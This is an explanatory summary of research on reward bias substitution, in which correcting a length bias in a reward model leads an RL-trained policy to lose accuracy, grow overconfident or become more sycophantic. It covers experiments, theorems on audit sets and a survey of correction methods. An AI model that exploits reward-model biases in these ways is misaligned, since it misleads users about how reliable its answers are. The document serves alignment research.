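After training a policy on a corrected reward, most teams check whether the answers improved overall and whether the targeted bias shrank. A policy can pass both checks and still get worse in some other way. Lamparth and colleagues study a failure they call reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They produced an example with a length penalty and proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule the problem out.

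### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

The team trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues audited, minus a penalty of λ/100 per token. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting for 600 steps at β = 0.02, with four random seeds.

The trained policies then answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and gave how likely each answer was to be right. A language model graded the answers against the known correct answers. To measure sycophancy, the team challenged the policies' correct answers to other questions and counted how often the policies switched to a wrong one.

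| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence higher when right (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

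The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information. GRPO without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The changes in accuracy, confidence and AUROC at λ = 8 were statistically significant, but the changes in sycophancy were not, perhaps because the policy already gave in so often before training.

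Lamparth and colleagues correctly describe the penalised policy as overconfident, but this is mostly because its accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8, with 15 of the 19 extra points coming from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. A test of 1,000 questions would not give an interval that wide unless the four runs differed a lot.

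Some of the lost accuracy could come from refusals, which the team didn't count. They think this is unlikely, partly because the grader compared each answer with a known one, but the grader would have marked a refusal as wrong too.

The penalty was also very strong relative to the bias it targeted. On open-ended prompts, this reward model's within-prompt correlation with length was only 0.13, and training without a penalty lengthened answers by just 12 tokens, though a 256-token limit during training may have kept them shorter. In the exact solution to the training objective, λ = 8 multiplies the odds of the shorter of two answers by $e^{0.08/0.02}$, or about 55, for each token of difference in length. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than it had before training. The penalty probably replaced a weak preference for long answers with a strong preference for short ones, and a correction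 fitted to the actual bias might have done less harm.

This result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite some support from *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which applied a similar penalty to three other policies and found that they became too ready to refuse. But that paper gave examples of the refusals and didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

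### How correcting one feature moves another

A simple model shows how a correction can have this kind of side effect. Measure each feature of an answer in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and suppose that the features are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$, the exact solution to the training objective is another normal distribution with the same covariance, and its mean shifts by

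$$\frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}.$$

A feature therefore changes during training both because it raises the reward directly and because it tends to accompany other features that raise the reward.

Suppose length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6, because longer answers contain more hedging. The reward gives each a weight of 1, and β is 1. Training then shifts length and confidence by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

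If the developer removes the weight on length, the shifts become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 1.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After the correction, confidence rises by 1.0 instead of 0.4, even though its weight in the reward is unchanged. The length bonus had favoured long, hedged answers and so had partly offset the reward for sounding sure. Stronger optimisation (a smaller β) makes this side effect larger, because every shift is divided by β.

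The direction of the change in confidence depends on how confidence correlates with length. If the correlation were +0.6, both features would rise by 1.6 under the original reward. Removing the weight on length would then make both rise less, with confidence rising by 1.0.

A negative correlation between length and confidence is plausible. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are unsure, and the audit by Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise hedging. But they didn't measure this correlation in their own policy's answers, or check whether the reward depended more on confidence after training.

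The same formula also allows a simpler explanation of the experiment. Suppose the reward gives confidence a weight of 0 and length a weight of −1. Length then falls by 1, and confidence still rises by 0.6 because shorter answers have less room for hedging. A run with the length penalty and no reward model would have shown how much of the rise in confidence came from the reward model favoring confident answers. The team doesn't report one, so the evidence for the side effect is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

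Length can also be tied to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after accounting for differences between models and between prompts, so a length penalty could encourage endorsement. When the models gave only a verdict in a separate query, that verdict had no reliable relationship with the length of the full answer.

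Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy became worse on both. In that case, reducing verbosity might reduce sycophancy too. The relationship evidently varies with the policy and the prompts, so a developer can't predict how reducing one bias will affect the other just by knowing which two biases are involved.

### Possible outcomes of a correction

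Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any untargeted bias changed.

| Answer quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
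| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The team uses TriviaQA accuracy to measure quality, and on that basis classifies the run at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. If they had used MMLU accuracy, which didn't fall, the same policies would have counted as neutral substitution. The label depends on how the developer measures quality, and a developer who checks only one benchmark can miss the damage entirely.

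The right-hand column includes any change in another bias, even a decrease, but the direction of a change matters as much as whether it occurs. In the example with a correlation of +0.6, removing the weight on length makes both biases smaller. If quality also rose, this result would count as a contaminated success, although most developers would welcome it.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. A length correction fitted to human judgements might succeed where the same method fitted to AI judgements fails, because length affects the two kinds of judgement differently.

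### Why an audit set can't distinguish the outcomes

An audit set is a fixed collection of answers for testing a reward model, such as RewardBench. The first theorem constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit set. Training on the corrected reward succeeds in one case and leads to contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection in the other three. Every score computed from the audit set is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

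The proof again uses the normal distribution, with three features: length, confidence and true quality. The reward is their sum, and the correction removes length. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set. The four cases differ only in which features are correlated in the starting policy's answers. The table gives an example of each case at β = 1.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
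|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Removing the length bonus lowers quality if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, because the bonus was also raising quality, and improves it if they tend to be worse. The audit set can't show which is true, because its answers didn't come from that policy. Adding more questions or testing for more biases doesn't help as long as the answers are fixed.

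The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and the second bias, so the second bias shrinks in the case labeled "substitution". The table uses −0.5, which makes the second bias grow, as the word suggests. The argument works with either sign.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common, and audit scores can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. These correlations are high enough to use the scores for discarding a bad reward model, but not for establishing that a particular correction worked.

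The theorem also requires the audit answers to differ from the starting policy's own. If a developer scores a large sample of the starting policy's answers, they can use the exact solution to estimate the outcome without any training. They weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, first with the original reward and then with the corrected one, and compare the weighted averages of quality and of each bias. The estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, because the weights become so unequal that only a few answers determine the result.

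According to the second theorem, measuring true quality and every listed bias in the answers of both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, however, nobody can measure true quality exactly or list every bias.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) found that the same Skywork reward model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that an AI judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A list of biases to correct can therefore miss many. For example, a policy could start inventing quotations without any change in the length, confidence or sycophancy of its responses.

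### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections on the five audited reward models. One subtracts the fitted curve of Huang and colleagues from the scores. The other, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the activations. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Subtracting the curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval prompts, but slightly strengthened the average within-prompt correlation. For each reward model, the table gives the within-prompt correlation and the length-adjusted win rate of the answers it picked after correction against those it picked before.

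| Reward model | Correlation before | After subtracting curve | After removing direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

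Subtracting the curve left all four newer models favouring shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, it left them favouring longer solutions, and this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. AllenAI's accuracy at picking correct solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

The change of direction probably comes from differences between prompts, which are counted as length bias in the single curve. Prompts that call for long answers may also receive higher scores on AlpacaEval, so the curve rises with length and subtracting it penalises length within each prompt. In mathematics, harder problems probably need longer solutions and receive lower scores, so the curve falls with length and subtracting it adds a bonus for longer solutions.

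The within-prompt correlation is more relevant to best-of-N, but the table doesn't justify using it to measure quality. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had by far the largest correlation after the curve was subtracted, yet its picks improved slightly. AllenAI's correlation was almost zero after the direction was removed, but its picks worsened the most of any model's. Removing the association with length may also have removed something useful.

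The re-test also doesn't show substitution, because the team didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other bias in the chosen answers. Overcorrection could equally explain the cases where quality fell. Most of the changes were small, and the team used the curve at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model.

The re-test isn't fully independent either, because three of its authors helped develop the method of Fein and colleagues, which performed better on average. But they report that this method failed on AllenAI's model, and they count it among the failures in their survey of published work.

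### A survey of 30 methods

For that survey, Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had all the evidence their second theorem requires.

Five corrections had at least one setting in which quality fell, though some of their results were very mixed. Two are the corrections in the re-test, although the papers that introduced them reported mostly good results. The third is the data balancing that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023, which lowered the win rate on one dataset but raised it on another. The fourth is a 2024 length penalty for direct preference optimisation by Park and colleagues. Its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting, but each setting had only one training run. The fifth is the length-balanced baseline in Bu and colleagues' work on overcorrection.

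Another twelve papers reported better policies but measured too few other biases to rule out that a new one had replaced the old one. Crome was among the more thorough of these. It reported answer length and the rate of refusing harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The remaining thirteen papers didn't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. No paper measured how confident a trained policy's answers were, though confidence is one of the features a length correction seems most likely to affect.

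The survey is strong evidence that testing is incomplete, but very weak evidence that the methods fail. Even a correction that works perfectly would be uncertified if its paper reported only a win rate and an average length, and most of these papers appeared before anyone had proposed the standard. *BiasReducer*, which is not among the 30, comes closer to meeting it because it measured verbosity, sycophancy and quality in two trained policies.

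### The recommended tests

Lamparth and colleagues turn the theorems into a set of tests for anyone who proposes a correction:

- Use the original and the corrected reward to train a policy briefly or select answers by best-of-N. Report the changes in quality and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families.
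- Fit the correction on at least two kinds of audit data, such as human and AI judgements, and check whether the outcome is the same.
- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.
- If quality doesn't improve, apply the correction at partial strength and report the results.

A correction can change the reward's spread, and a larger spread acts like a smaller β, so training optimises the reward more strongly even when β stays the same. In the first two-feature example, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 1 - 1.2}$, or 0.89, before the correction and 1 after it. Scaling the corrected reward back to its original spread lowers the rise in confidence from 1.0 to 0.89, which is still more than twice the 0.4 rise under the uncorrected reward. The change in spread therefore explains only a little of the side effect in this example, but it could explain much more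 in a real reward model.

Testing partial corrections helps to explain why a full correction lowered quality. If half the correction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If no strength improves on it, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the correction removed useful information, but the original bias may also have been doing little harm. Their length penalty experiment is a short version of this test, and accuracy was lower at both λ = 4 and λ = 8 than with no penalty. Because the length bias was weak to begin with, values well below 4 would have been more informative.

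Passing every test shows only that no substitution occurred among the biases on the developer's list, at the values of β tested. The training runs also take a lot of compute, since testing one correction at one strength with two rewards, two starting policies and four seeds requires 16 runs. Best-of-N needs much less compute and would catch many problems, but it can choose only from answers the starting policy already gives, while training can shift a policy towards answers it used to give very rarely.
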